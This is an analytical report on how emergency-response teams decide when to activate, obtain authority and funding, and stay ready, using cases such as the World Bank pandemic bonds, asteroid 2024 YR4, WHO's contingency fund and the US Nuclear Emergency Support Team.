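COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, two months after WHO's declaration. The company that checked the figures also needed data from the following week, and dated its report 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that $63.3 million was paid in April and the remaining $132.5 million, from the bonds, was due on 15 May. The countries did not receive the last of the money until September.

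The World Bank points out that when COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. This is a reasonable defence, because the money was for those countries. But the same figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, so poor countries had to buy masks and ventilators when everyone else was buying them too. The 12-week wait is especially hard to defend in a design for early action, because an outbreak can grow so much in that time.

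The formula also failed during the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) mentions the scrutiny that followed when some of the contracts did not pay out. More than 2,000 people died, but almost all the deaths were in Congo, and the contracts required at least 20 in a second country. The facility also had a separate cash fund, which its steering body could release at its discretion. This fund paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019, and transfers took only days after approval.

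One advantage of the bonds over ordinary aid was that investors could not back out once COVID-19 had met the conditions, whereas some early pledges for the 2026 Ebola outbreak shrank within a week. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. The main mistake was probably relying on deaths and elapsed time, which accumulate late, rather than using a formula at all. A better contract might have released a small sum at the first sign of international spread and the rest later, although investors would have charged more for the extra risk. The World Bank did not renew the contracts when they expired in July 2020.

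### A numerical threshold: asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have the unusual advantage of being able to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact years ahead. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers that works with the United Nations, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A group of space agencies considers planning a space mission if the object is also wider than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. IAWN (2025) gives a 10% chance of impact as the threshold for planning on the ground.

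The first real test of these rules was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the response for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

| Date | Chance of impact in December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A telescope in Chile found the asteroid |
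| 21 January 2025 | About 0.5% to 1% | Three centres calculated slightly different values |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | All three agreed that it had passed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notified the UN, its first such warning outside an exercise |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaked |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

The rise and sudden fall did not surprise specialists. Early observations fix an asteroid's path only roughly, so astronomers calculate the region where it could be on the day of the possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the share of this region that Earth takes up. If the region is 77 times as wide as Earth and every position is equally likely, the chance is 1.3%. Better observations shrink the region, so Earth's share grows as long as Earth remains inside it. At 32 times Earth's width, the chance is 3.1%. Once Earth lies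 outside the region, the chance drops almost to zero. In late January Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for these calculations, expected that the chance might reach 4% or 5% before it dropped.

Of the warnings that start at a 1.3% chance of impact, at most 13% should rise to 10%. If more did, more than 1.3% of these warnings would end in an impact, and the first figure would have been too low. Planners on the ground can therefore expect to start work after at most about one such warning in eight.

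The space agencies could have begun planning a mission in February, because the asteroid met all their criteria. They decided to wait until about the end of April, when it would fade from view and they would have the best data. This was sensible, and it exposes a gap in the simple activation rule, which compares acting now with never acting. Suppose that waiting will settle whether the danger is real, but will lose a fraction d of what the team could have averted. It is better to act now only if

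pdL > (1 − p)C

With the earlier figures of $200,000 and $100 million, the threshold is 0.4% if waiting loses half the benefit, as it might in a fast epidemic, and about 17% if waiting loses only 1%. For 2024 YR4, waiting lost little, but it may have lost something. A NASA team later found that a scouting mission would ideally have launched in December 2025, and the team's leader thought nobody could build one that quickly.

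The warning used up some public attention. More than 75 news reports appeared within four weeks, and one newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact zone to include more countries. The European Space Agency advised its partners to explain that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Borzych considers the publicity mostly a success, but he wrote for NASA and relied mainly on press coverage, which cannot show whether people will take the next warning less seriously. IAWN had put the probability of impact at about 1%. If such estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 of these warnings should end without an impact.

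### The early-warning forecasting centre

Most dangers have no calculated probability, so somebody has to estimate one. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022), Linch Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, proposed an organisation of 50 to 1,000 people to do this full time, mainly for pandemics and AI. Zhang compared it to a hedge fund, which turns large amounts of information into prices.

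Its "cold teams" would review each question, such as the chance of an extremely deadly pandemic in the next year, every 3 to 12 months. "Signal teams" would look for changes, such as reports of unusual pneumonia in one city. "Hot teams" would then revise the probabilities within 24 hours. Most employees would collect data, write precise questions or deal with the people using the answers, rather than forecast. When a probability passed a preset threshold, the centre would privately alert a few trusted decision-makers, such as large funders. Zhang thought two or three weeks' warning of a very severe pandemic could be extremely valuable.

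Sentinel's foresight team is a tiny version of this, except that it publishes its results. Zhang preferred secrecy, partly because some forecasts might give dangerous people ideas. Secrecy would also protect the centre's credibility, since fewer people would know about its false alarms. But outsiders could not check its record, and a new funder would have little reason to trust a probability of 5% from forecasters whose past forecasts were secret.

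Governments can build such centres too. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Cloudy With a Chance of Covid* describes the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers's case for a national disease forecasting centre in the United States, and CDC opened one in 2022. Zhang considered putting his centre inside a government, but thought on balance that the centre would lose too much control over which questions it asked and how people responded.

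Zhang was more attracted to pairing forecasting with a response team. Some effective altruists had seen COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine coming, but few did much about them. A team waiting for the forecasts would at least have to decide how to respond. A commenter objected that Zhang had given little evidence that the forecasts would be valuable, because he did not say which actions the extra weeks of warning would allow or how much good those actions would do. The objection is fair, and a response team would have to answer it before setting a threshold for activation.

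The activation rule gives another reason to connect forecasters with responders. Forecasters can estimate p, but responders know what activation costs and have the best idea of what it would achieve. The two groups can have different employers, but they need to agree on the figures before an emergency, while responders are less tempted to exaggerate what they could do and forecasters are less afraid of looking foolish.

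### Activating in stages

A team can also activate in stages. It might have one person check the danger for a day, then bring in five people for a few days, and call up everyone only if the danger still looks real. Each step takes a different amount of work and therefore has its own threshold. ALERT's plan for a minor investigation followed by active forecasting worked this way.

The conditions for each stage do not all have to be numerical. Alex D, commenting on Jan_Kulveit and technicalities' proposal, suggested four triggers for biological dangers: an early warning from disease surveillance, a new development in biotechnology, a change in international norms that affects state weapons programmes, and signs that a private group wanted an extremely dangerous pathogen. Only disease surveillance is likely to give a team something to count. For the other three, the team would have to describe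 examples in advance and let someone judge whether a new event resembles them.

The first stage should include any task that will soon become impossible. Radar can measure an asteroid's path very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The one suitable radar in operation could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, just as astronomers were confirming that it deserved special attention. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January and had time available, but its astronomers had not heard about the asteroid, and no automatic system alerted them. Borzych describes the difficulty as balancing early alerts against too many false alarms. At present, asteroids reach the lowest level of concern only two or three times a year, so early alerts would add only a few emails. But two new observatories may find about ten times as many near-Earth objects, which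 could change the balance.

A second check before full activation can cost more than it saves. For the forecasters who raise about 6.1 alarms in ten years, 0.9 of them real, suppose that a $10,000 check dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones. Full activations fall to about 1.4 in ten years, which saves roughly $0.9 million, but wrongly dismissing real alarms loses $4.5 million on average. The check is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs at least about $1 million in total, including the damage to credibility. A team can reduce this problem by doing the most urgent cheap work during the check.

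### Who may raise the alarm

Suppose five forecasters each have a 60% chance of noticing a real emergency in its first week, and a 1% chance of mistakenly seeing one in an ordinary week. If any one of them can raise the alarm, they catch the emergency in its first week 99% of the time, but also raise about 2.5 false alarms a year. If three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but they catch the emergency that week only 68% of the time. Real forecasters read the same news and make the same mistakes, so the two rules would differ less in practice. Still, it makes sense to let one person start the first stage and to require agreement for the most expensive one.

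In the asteroid response, three centres separately calculated the probability of impact and compared results before IAWN notified the UN. But informal warnings had begun two weeks earlier. On 14 January, Rusty Schweickart of the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroids, contacted the astronomer Andy Rivkin, who then asked NASA about using the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody had to approve Schweickart's message, and sending it took almost no effort.

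A government may not report a disease outbreak for fear of travel bans, although the International Health Regulations require it to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. WHO therefore also collects reports from other sources. An independent team should do the same, and should let its junior members report a concern without going through a manager.

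### When to stand down

Teams can find it hard to stop, especially if stopping looks like an admission that they were wrong to start. Each week, the team should repeat the comparison used to decide on activation, ignoring what it has already spent. It should stop if the loss that another week of work would avert is less than that week's cost.

It helps to write the conditions beforehand. On 4 February 2025, while the danger from the asteroid 2024 YR4 was still growing, IAWN decided that it would issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. The third condition covered the possibility that observations would end before the risk was resolved. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability fell below 1% by 21 February, and the network kept watching to confirm the fall before it gave the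 all-clear on 24 February. Waiting for confirmation helps a team avoid stopping and restarting every time a probability crosses the same line, which would confuse the people who rely on it.

An expiry date also helps, if people take it seriously. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless it renews them. Yet WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and was still renewing it more than ten years later. Polio may well deserve the attention, but people are unlikely to treat a decade-old declaration as urgent.

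Astronomers can keep observing an asteroid after a response team stands down. After the all-clear for Earth, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3%. Such an impact could threaten satellites, but neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Astronomers used the Webb telescope again in February 2026, when the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) predicts that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. The Webb observations ruled out an impact two years before telescopes on the ground could have done so.

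## Who gives a team its authority, access and money?

Most emergency work happens in places where someone else is in charge, so a team may need legal authority, a visa or money before it can help, even after it decides to activate. Astronomers, by contrast, could keep observing the asteroid 2024 YR4 without permission.

### Agencies, invited experts and private groups

| | What it can do on the first day | What can block it | To whom it answers |
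|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory agency | Give orders, such as isolating a patient | Courts, other levels of government, the national border | Ministers, the legislature and the courts |
| Expert team that enters by invitation | Analyse reports and offer help, then start field work once the host agrees | A government that refuses or delays | The host government and its own employer |
| Private group | Publish, telephone people and build tools | Regulators, missing data, officials who ignore it | Donors, its board and the ordinary law |

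A statutory agency gets its powers from legislation. In the United States, CDC can detain a traveller who arrives with Ebola or one of several other diseases. But these powers are often narrower than an agency would like in an emergency. During COVID-19, CDC ordered landlords to stop evicting tenants, because people who lost their homes might spread the virus. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the ban, ruling that Congress had probably never given CDC that power. By then CDC had kept some form of the ban in place for most of a year, so an agency can sometimes act for months before a court stops it.

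Invited experts cannot give orders, but their hosts can show them patients, samples and records that an outsider could not demand. The same organisation can have legal powers in one setting and rely on invitations in another. CDC, for example, has legal powers at the border, but it normally waits for a state to invite it before investigating an outbreak there.

A private group can start fastest when its work needs no permission. VaccinateCA needed none to make its phone calls, but other useful work does require it. Early in 2020 Helen Chu, an infectious-disease researcher in Seattle, had a large collection of nasal swabs from an influenza study. Officials would not let her team test them for the new coronavirus because the laboratory was not certified for medical tests and the participants had not consented to this one. In late February the team tested some anyway and found the virus in a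 teenager who had not recently travelled abroad, which showed that it was already spreading locally. Within days, regulators told the team to stop.

Private groups can avoid some of these problems by arranging access beforehand. If a forecasting charity has already signed a data agreement with a health ministry, it can start work as an invited team when an outbreak begins.

### What WHO can do without a government's consent

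The International Health Regulations bind every WHO member that has not opted out, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) explains. Countries can also reject individual sets of amendments, so they do not all follow the same version. Under the regulations, an outbreak that a government has not reported would go roughly like this:

1. WHO hears of the outbreak from a doctor, a newspaper or another country.
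2. It asks the government to verify the report. The government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.
3. WHO offers to help assess the danger. Under the amended text published by the Council of the EU, it "shall offer" this help, so it has no choice about making the offer.
4. If the government refuses, WHO can share what it knows with other countries, provided that the danger is serious enough.
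5. WHO sends experts only if the government asks for them or accepts the offer.

An outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, tested these rules in Tanzania in January 2025. WHO publicly reported suspected cases on 14 January, but the health minister replied that the samples had tested negative. On 20 January Tanzania's president confirmed a case, with WHO's head beside her. WHO's *Allocations*, a record of payments from its emergency fund, shows that the fund released $3 million the same day for a "government-led response". So WHO could warn the world before the government confirmed the outbreak, but its main support arrived afterwards.

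Governments have been careful to keep WHO's authority limited. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 states that WHO cannot order a country to impose lockdowns, travel bans or compulsory vaccination.

A government may also bear most of the cost of announcing an outbreak and receive little of the benefit. Suppose an announcement would cost a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism but save the world $20 billion. If only 5% of that saving falls within the country, it gains $1 billion and loses $2 billion. A government that cares only about its own people will keep quiet unless other countries pay it enough to cover the $1 billion difference.

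### Consent to disaster aid

The rule for other disasters is similar. In 1991, the UN General Assembly said in resolution 46/182 that humanitarian aid should be provided with the affected country's consent and, in principle, in response to its appeal.

A government that withholds access can seriously hinder relief, as Myanmar's did after Cyclone Nargis. The storm struck on 2 May 2008 and left nearly 140,000 people dead or missing. The military government accepted supplies but delayed visas for most foreign aid workers, while American, French and British ships loaded with aid waited offshore. France's foreign minister suggested that the United Nations should authorise delivery without Myanmar's consent, but other governments opposed this. Three weeks after the storm, the UN secretary-general persuaded Myanmar's ruler to admit foreign aid workers, and a group led by neighbouring countries coordinated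 much of the relief.

In 2016 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished draft rules that would bar a government from "arbitrarily" refusing outside help. The rules would also require a government to seek help when a disaster clearly exceeded its capacity. They are not yet binding. Even if they become a treaty, someone would have to decide within days whether a refusal was arbitrary, and no court works that quickly.

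There are still good reasons to require consent. A powerful country could use a disaster as a pretext for invasion, and foreign teams can do little in villages where officials are working against them. Consent can also come quickly. When an earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, the military government, which was fighting a civil war, made a rare appeal for foreign help. WHO released $5 million the next day.

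A government's consent does not always give a team access, because armed groups may control the roads. According to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026), the UN's head of relief warned that "money alone won't get us there", and had called for urgent diplomacy to let aid workers reach five of the 12 crises that received this money in October.

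### The Incident Command System

Once a team has permission to enter, it has to work with everyone else who is there. The best-known method for organising this came from fighting wildfires. In the autumn of 1970, fires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Crews arrived from many fire services, which had different words for the same equipment, incompatible radios and separate chains of command. Congress then paid for the US Forest Service to work with state and local fire services on a common system, which they developed during the 1970s and called the Incident Command System (ICS). In 2004 the federal government made it the national standard for all kinds of emergencies.

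An incident commander has overall responsibility. Four section chiefs report to the commander:

- Operations does the work, such as fighting the fire.
- Planning collects information and drafts the plan for the next shift, which usually lasts 12 or 24 hours.
- Logistics supplies food, vehicles and equipment.
- Finance and administration tracks costs and contracts.

Three more officers handle public information, safety and contact with other organisations. At a small incident, one person may do all of these jobs, and the commander appoints separate people only as the incident grows. People take the positions they have trained for, so a fire captain may direct someone who normally outranks her.

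The system also limits each supervisor's "span of control" to between three and seven people, ideally about five, because a supervisor in smoke with a bad radio cannot keep track of twenty. If everyone directs exactly five, 125 front-line workers need 31 supervisors: 25 team leaders, five people above them and one commander. The drawback is that a message from the front line has to pass through a team leader and another supervisor before it reaches the commander.

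If several organisations have legal responsibility for the same incident, they can form a "unified command". When a tanker leaks oil near an American port, for example, the Coast Guard, the state's environmental agency and the ship's owner may all be members. They keep their separate legal powers but agree on one set of objectives and appoint one operations chief, so that crews don't receive conflicting orders. This works only if the members can agree, because none can overrule the others on everything.

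### Where incident command works and where it fails

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large Californian fire department and found that its command system was more flexible than it looks on an organisation chart. Commanders added and removed positions as a fire changed, let authority pass to whoever had the right expertise, and allowed crews to improvise within limits. These firefighters had trained together and used the same system constantly.

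Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre, who studied urban search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters, were more sceptical of incident command. They concluded that it works best when the people using it already belong to a community, the work is familiar, and few new groups appear during the disaster. Donald Moynihan, who compared several large American emergencies, found that members of an incident command still shared and contested authority, and that the formal hierarchy needed trust to support it.

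British emergency services have struggled with the same problem. After a bomb killed 22 people at Manchester Arena in 2017, the fire service took more than two hours to reach the scene, partly because it could not get clear information from the police. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a later simulation in which 30 senior commanders from 11 organisations responded to a shooting at a shopping centre. The researchers recorded who spoke to whom and how well the commanders coordinated during the attack, 48 hours later and three weeks later.

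During the simulated attack, most communication went through the police. They concentrated so hard on the overall strategy that they missed important information from others, which delayed decisions. Later, more organisations talked to each other directly, and coordination improved. The researchers recommend "boundary spanners", people whose only job is to carry information between organisations. This seems sensible, but one simulation cannot show that centralised communication caused the problems. The attack phase was also the most urgent and confusing, and the commanders had more practice working together by the end.

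A global catastrophe would probably bring together strangers to do unfamiliar work, with many volunteer groups turning up uninvited. Incident command works worst in these conditions, but a response team can still use its simpler practices, such as writing a plan for each shift and making clear who is in charge of what. A small outside team should also know enough about the system to ask for the liaison officer instead of calling a busy commander.

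### The unilateralist's curse

A private group can sometimes act without permission, but then nobody can stop it if it is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the risk of such a mistake grows with the number of groups able to act, even if they all mean well.

Suppose that N groups could each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing how to make a dangerous virus so that others can develop defences. The step has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value. Each group makes an estimate, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, let p be the chance that any one group mistakenly thinks it is useful. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is then

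P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, suppose that the true value of acting is −1 and that errors in each group's estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging that acting is worthwhile. The chance that at least one group acts is 29% with two groups, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The chance rises even though each group's judgement is no worse, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

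Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic group decides. The table below applies their model to five groups under three rules. The harmful step has a value of −1 and the useful step +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful step happens | Chance that the useful step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
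| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well in the model, but the model assumes that groups make independent errors. Real groups, like forecasters, often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, because five groups then behave more like two or three, but they also make a majority less reliable.

### Ways to avoid the curse

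Groups can start by sharing their data and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and it defeats the purpose if sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

A group can also be more cautious on its own. An experienced bidder at an auction bids less than she thinks the item is worth, because if she wins, everyone else thought it was worth less. Similarly, a group should ask what it would believe if every other group had decided not to act. If the errors are the same as before and true values are also spread normally around zero, each group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. With four groups, this rule reduces the chance that one of them takes the harmful step from 50% to about 9%, while the chance that one takes the useful step falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. But to use the rule, a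 group needs to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and in real decisions it rarely has a numerical estimate of an action's value.

Finally, groups can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If there is no time for a vote, a group can imagine one and act only if it expects most of the others to approve. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules the following February. Researchers could wait several months, but people responding to an outbreak usually can't. Deferring to national law is quick, but it doesn't help much when groups in many countries could act, since the country with the loosest rules may decide for everyone.

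### The harm done by waiting for permission

The most obvious objection is that many people who ignored authority turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have done better if everyone had followed their principle. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would probably have opposed the leak.

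Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for this. If so, a team should ask whether people in its own field act independently too often or too rarely. Independent bloggers probably do so too often, while staff in a health ministry may well do so too rarely.

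The advice to defer is incomplete until a team knows whom it should defer to. The publication of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 illustrates this. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus, but officials had told them not to publish without permission. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let a colleague abroad post his team's sequence online. Chinese authorities released other sequences within about a day and temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". Companies used the genome to start designing tests and vaccines almost immediately. Zhang would have kept quiet if he had deferred to existing rules, but he might well have published if he had deferred to how he imagined virologists would vote.

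A team can act alone more freely when it can undo what it does and a mistake would affect few people. VaccinateCA could correct a wrong entry about a pharmacy within minutes. Nobody can take back instructions for making a virus once they are published, and a false public warning about a city's water might cause a dangerous panic before anyone corrected it. Before taking steps like these, a team should at least consult one well-informed person who is likely to disagree.

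### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Teams that have legal powers create a different danger, because officials may keep those powers after the emergency ends. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended almost two years later, a new law made several of the powers permanent. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

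An expiry date works better if renewal becomes harder each time. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a legislature should need a simple majority to extend an emergency for two months, then 60%, then 70%, and 80% for every later extension, so that a minority could eventually end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the votes.

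Governments can avoid strict safeguards by using a different law. For COVID-19, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. A minister could renew it every month, and it lasted 750 days. Under Britain's emergency law, regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if parliament does not approve them. But the government based its lockdown mainly on an older public health law with weaker checks. People who draft safeguards should therefore look at all the laws that grant similar powers, whether to close a border or to shut down an AI system.

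Outside review can also be quick enough to change a response during the emergency, whereas an inquiry that reports years later can only help with the next one. In May 2020 France's highest administrative court, which had no part in running the response, ruled that a blanket ban on gatherings in places of worship went too far and gave the government eight days to change it.

Strong emergency powers may not save lives. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions in many countries' constitutions and found that natural disasters killed more people where the provisions gave the executive more power, after accounting for the disasters' severity. The result surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that some governments used disasters to strengthen their own position. Countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways that raise death tolls,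 so the finding is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths.

Private teams and technical experts should also limit what they collect. Singapore's government told people that data from its contact-tracing app would be used only to trace contacts, but in January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could use it in criminal investigations. Before asking the public to trust them, anyone who builds such a system should decide who may see the data and when to delete it.

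### Emergency money that is already in the bank

A team with permission and a good plan may still have to wait for money. EpiFor lost a willing donor because it had no quick way to accept $100,000, and the pandemic bonds paid out only after COVID-19 had spread around the world. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE) and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) avoid much of this delay by collecting money first and deciding how to use it later.

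| | CFE | CERF |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | WHO | The UN's humanitarian office |
| What it pays for | WHO's response to health emergencies | UN agencies' work in humanitarian crises of any kind |
| Speed | Can release money within 24 hours of a request | Work on sudden crises starts on average two days after an application |
| Spending in 2025 | Nearly $30 million | About $312 million by the end of November |
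| Spending in 2026 | Over $10 million by the end of June | $483 million by 2 October |

The CFE can pay before anyone knows what the danger is. On 2 May 2026, the day WHO heard about the outbreak on the MV Hondius, the fund released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde, apparently the same outbreak. It released $500,000 for Ebola in Congo on 15 May, when the laboratory confirmed the virus, and another $3.4 million for Congo and Uganda four days later. The $3.9 million for Ebola was only about 0.2% of what donors pledged over the next six weeks, but it was available while they were still deciding.

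The fund's own finances are weak. WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies* (2026), the annual report for 2025, records contributions of only $10.6 million that year. The fund spent almost three times that, even though its spending had fallen from $51.5 million in 2024. WHO's *Contributions* shows that Norway, Ireland and Canada gave nearly 90% of the 2025 contributions. Donors had pledged or paid more than $17 million by the middle of 2026, but WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) still called the balance "critically low". The fund continued to pay out after that, including $490,000 for Yemen in September. At this size it can start several responses, but two or three large outbreaks at once could empty it.

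CERF is much larger, though its income is far below its annual target of $1 billion. CERF's *Facts and Figures* (2025) projected about $400 million in income for 2025, the lowest in a decade. At the pledging event for 2026, donors pledged just over $300 million, down from $351 million a year earlier. By contrast, UN Geneva reports that a $2 billion American package tripled the money in UN funds for 18 crises. But money assigned to known crises cannot help much with an unforeseen one, which is the main reason to have a general fund.

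CERF is fastest when it has agreed in advance what will trigger a payment and how agencies will spend the money. By November 2025 it had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans, covering 5.6 million people (CERF, 2025). In Bangladesh in 2024 it released money 16 minutes after a flood warning, and help reached people five days before the flood peaked. When Hurricane Melissa approached the Caribbean in October 2025, Haiti and Cuba had such plans and received $4 million each, on 21 and 24 October respectively. Jamaica received $4 million through CERF's ordinary rapid procedure once the hurricane made landfall on 28 October. The plans work well for storms and floods, where forecasts are good and people know what they will need, but they would be harder to write for an unfamiliar catastrophe.

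Money can also arrive late because applicants ask for it late. An independent review of CERF's response to the 2015–16 El Niño, a climate pattern that brought drought and flooding to many countries, found that most country teams asked for money only once people were already suffering.

Neither fund would pay a small independent team directly. The CFE supports WHO's own operations, and CERF gives money only to UN agencies, which passed about 16% of their 2025 CERF funding on to local and national partners. Charities have a better chance with the separate UN funds for individual countries. InterAction's *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026) says that emergency grants from these funds take 8 to 20 days and go to partners selected beforehand. A charity therefore needs to pass the financial checks before an emergency and have enough money of its own to work for the first three weeks.

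## How does a team stay ready when its emergency rarely comes?

A team with funding and permission to work still needs people who will come when called and can do the job. Firefighters keep their skills by using them regularly. A team for global catastrophes may wait ten years for an emergency, while its members change jobs, have children and forget what they learned at the last exercise.

### Standing, reserve and ad hoc teams

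| | Standing team | Reserve | Ad hoc team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in a quiet year | Full salaries | A small permanent staff and some exercises | Nothing |
| Time to start | Hours | Days | Days or weeks, including recruitment |
| Skill | Members know each other and the procedures, but may lack real work to practise on | Members are current in their own fields but rusty as a team | The organiser can recruit for the actual problem, but members have never trained together |
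| Keeping people | Good people may get bored and leave | Members drift away without anyone noticing | The team usually dissolves afterwards |

If two weeks' work by 30 people costs $200,000, as in the activation example, a standing team of 30 costs $5.2 million a year. A reserve of the same size that meets for two weeks a year costs $200,000, plus the salaries of the few people who run it. For the extra $5 million, the standing team might respond two days sooner, which may or may not be worth the money. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, cases grow by 59% in two days.

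Retention is a less obvious problem, because a team that replaces everyone who leaves still has a full roster. But if a fifth of the reservists leave each year, only about half of the people who trained together will still be there after three years (0.8³ = 51%). To prevent this, Jan_Kulveit and technicalities wanted ALERT's permanent staff to collect regular updates from each reservist and coach them in useful skills.

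### How many reservists are enough?

Suppose a team needs eight skills and has one reservist for each, and each reservist is 90% likely to be free. The chance that all eight can come is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With two reservists per skill, the chance that both are busy is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the chance that the team can cover all eight skills rises to 0.99⁸, or 92%.

As with ALERT's teams of five and ten, these chances aren't really independent. In a pandemic, many reservists fall ill in the same month, closed schools keep parents at home, and employers cancel leave. The US health department (HHS) expected high rates of absence from work in its own pandemic exercise in 2019. If the emergency cuts each reservist's chance of being free from 90% to 60%, the team needs five people per skill to be as reliable as it was with two:

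| Reservists per skill | All eight skills covered if each person is 90% likely to be free | If each is 60% likely to be free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 | 99% | 59% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 81% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 92% |

With five people for each skill, the 30 to 50 people ALERT planned would cover about eight skills, but ALERT wanted many more.

The right-hand column is still too optimistic because it is calculated as if each reservist's availability were independent of the others' once the emergency has begun, which isn't true of two doctors at the same hospital. Suppose each is free 90% of the time, but whenever one is unavailable, there is a 50% chance that the other is too. Both are then unavailable 5% of the time instead of 1%. If the same is true of every pair, the chance of covering all eight skills falls from 92% to 66%.

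A team can make it more likely that enough members are free in an emergency by recruiting people with different employers in different cities, and by getting employers to agree in writing to release them. It should also check who would be available for each type of danger. A hospital doctor may be free to help after a cyberattack but not in a pandemic, when a retired doctor might be. ALERT's founders considered enlisting whole teams from existing organisations. This would help with skill, because the members would already be used to working together, but a single manager could withdraw an entire team.

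### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The US Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) has prepared for about fifty years to find and disarm a terrorist's nuclear bomb. As far as the public knows, no terrorist has ever had one.

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless someone paid $200,000. Scientists from the government's nuclear weapons laboratories rushed to help, but they and their equipment landed at different airports, and they had no power drills to fit radiation detectors into their rented vans. The fullest account of the response is by Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two officials from the agency that runs NEST, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). According to Michigan Public's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024), the team never entered the city. The FBI left a bag of fake money, but nobody collected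 it, and the threat turned out to be a hoax.

The scientists in Boston were an ad hoc team with some of the best experts in the world, and they failed at transport and tools. President Ford was appalled. In November an official at the Atomic Energy Commission gave its Nevada office the job of responding to such threats, and that office set up what was then called the Nuclear Emergency Search Team. (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dates the team's formation to a year later.)

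NEST is mostly a reserve. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, explains that its members kept their jobs in fields such as weapons design but took part in exercises and agreed to deploy in a crisis. Most members are still laboratory volunteers, and they take turns on call, day and night. NEST's rarest skill, knowing how nuclear weapons work, stays current without extra training because the members who have it use it in their regular jobs. No employer gives people the same regular practice in the skills a general team for global catastrophes would need.

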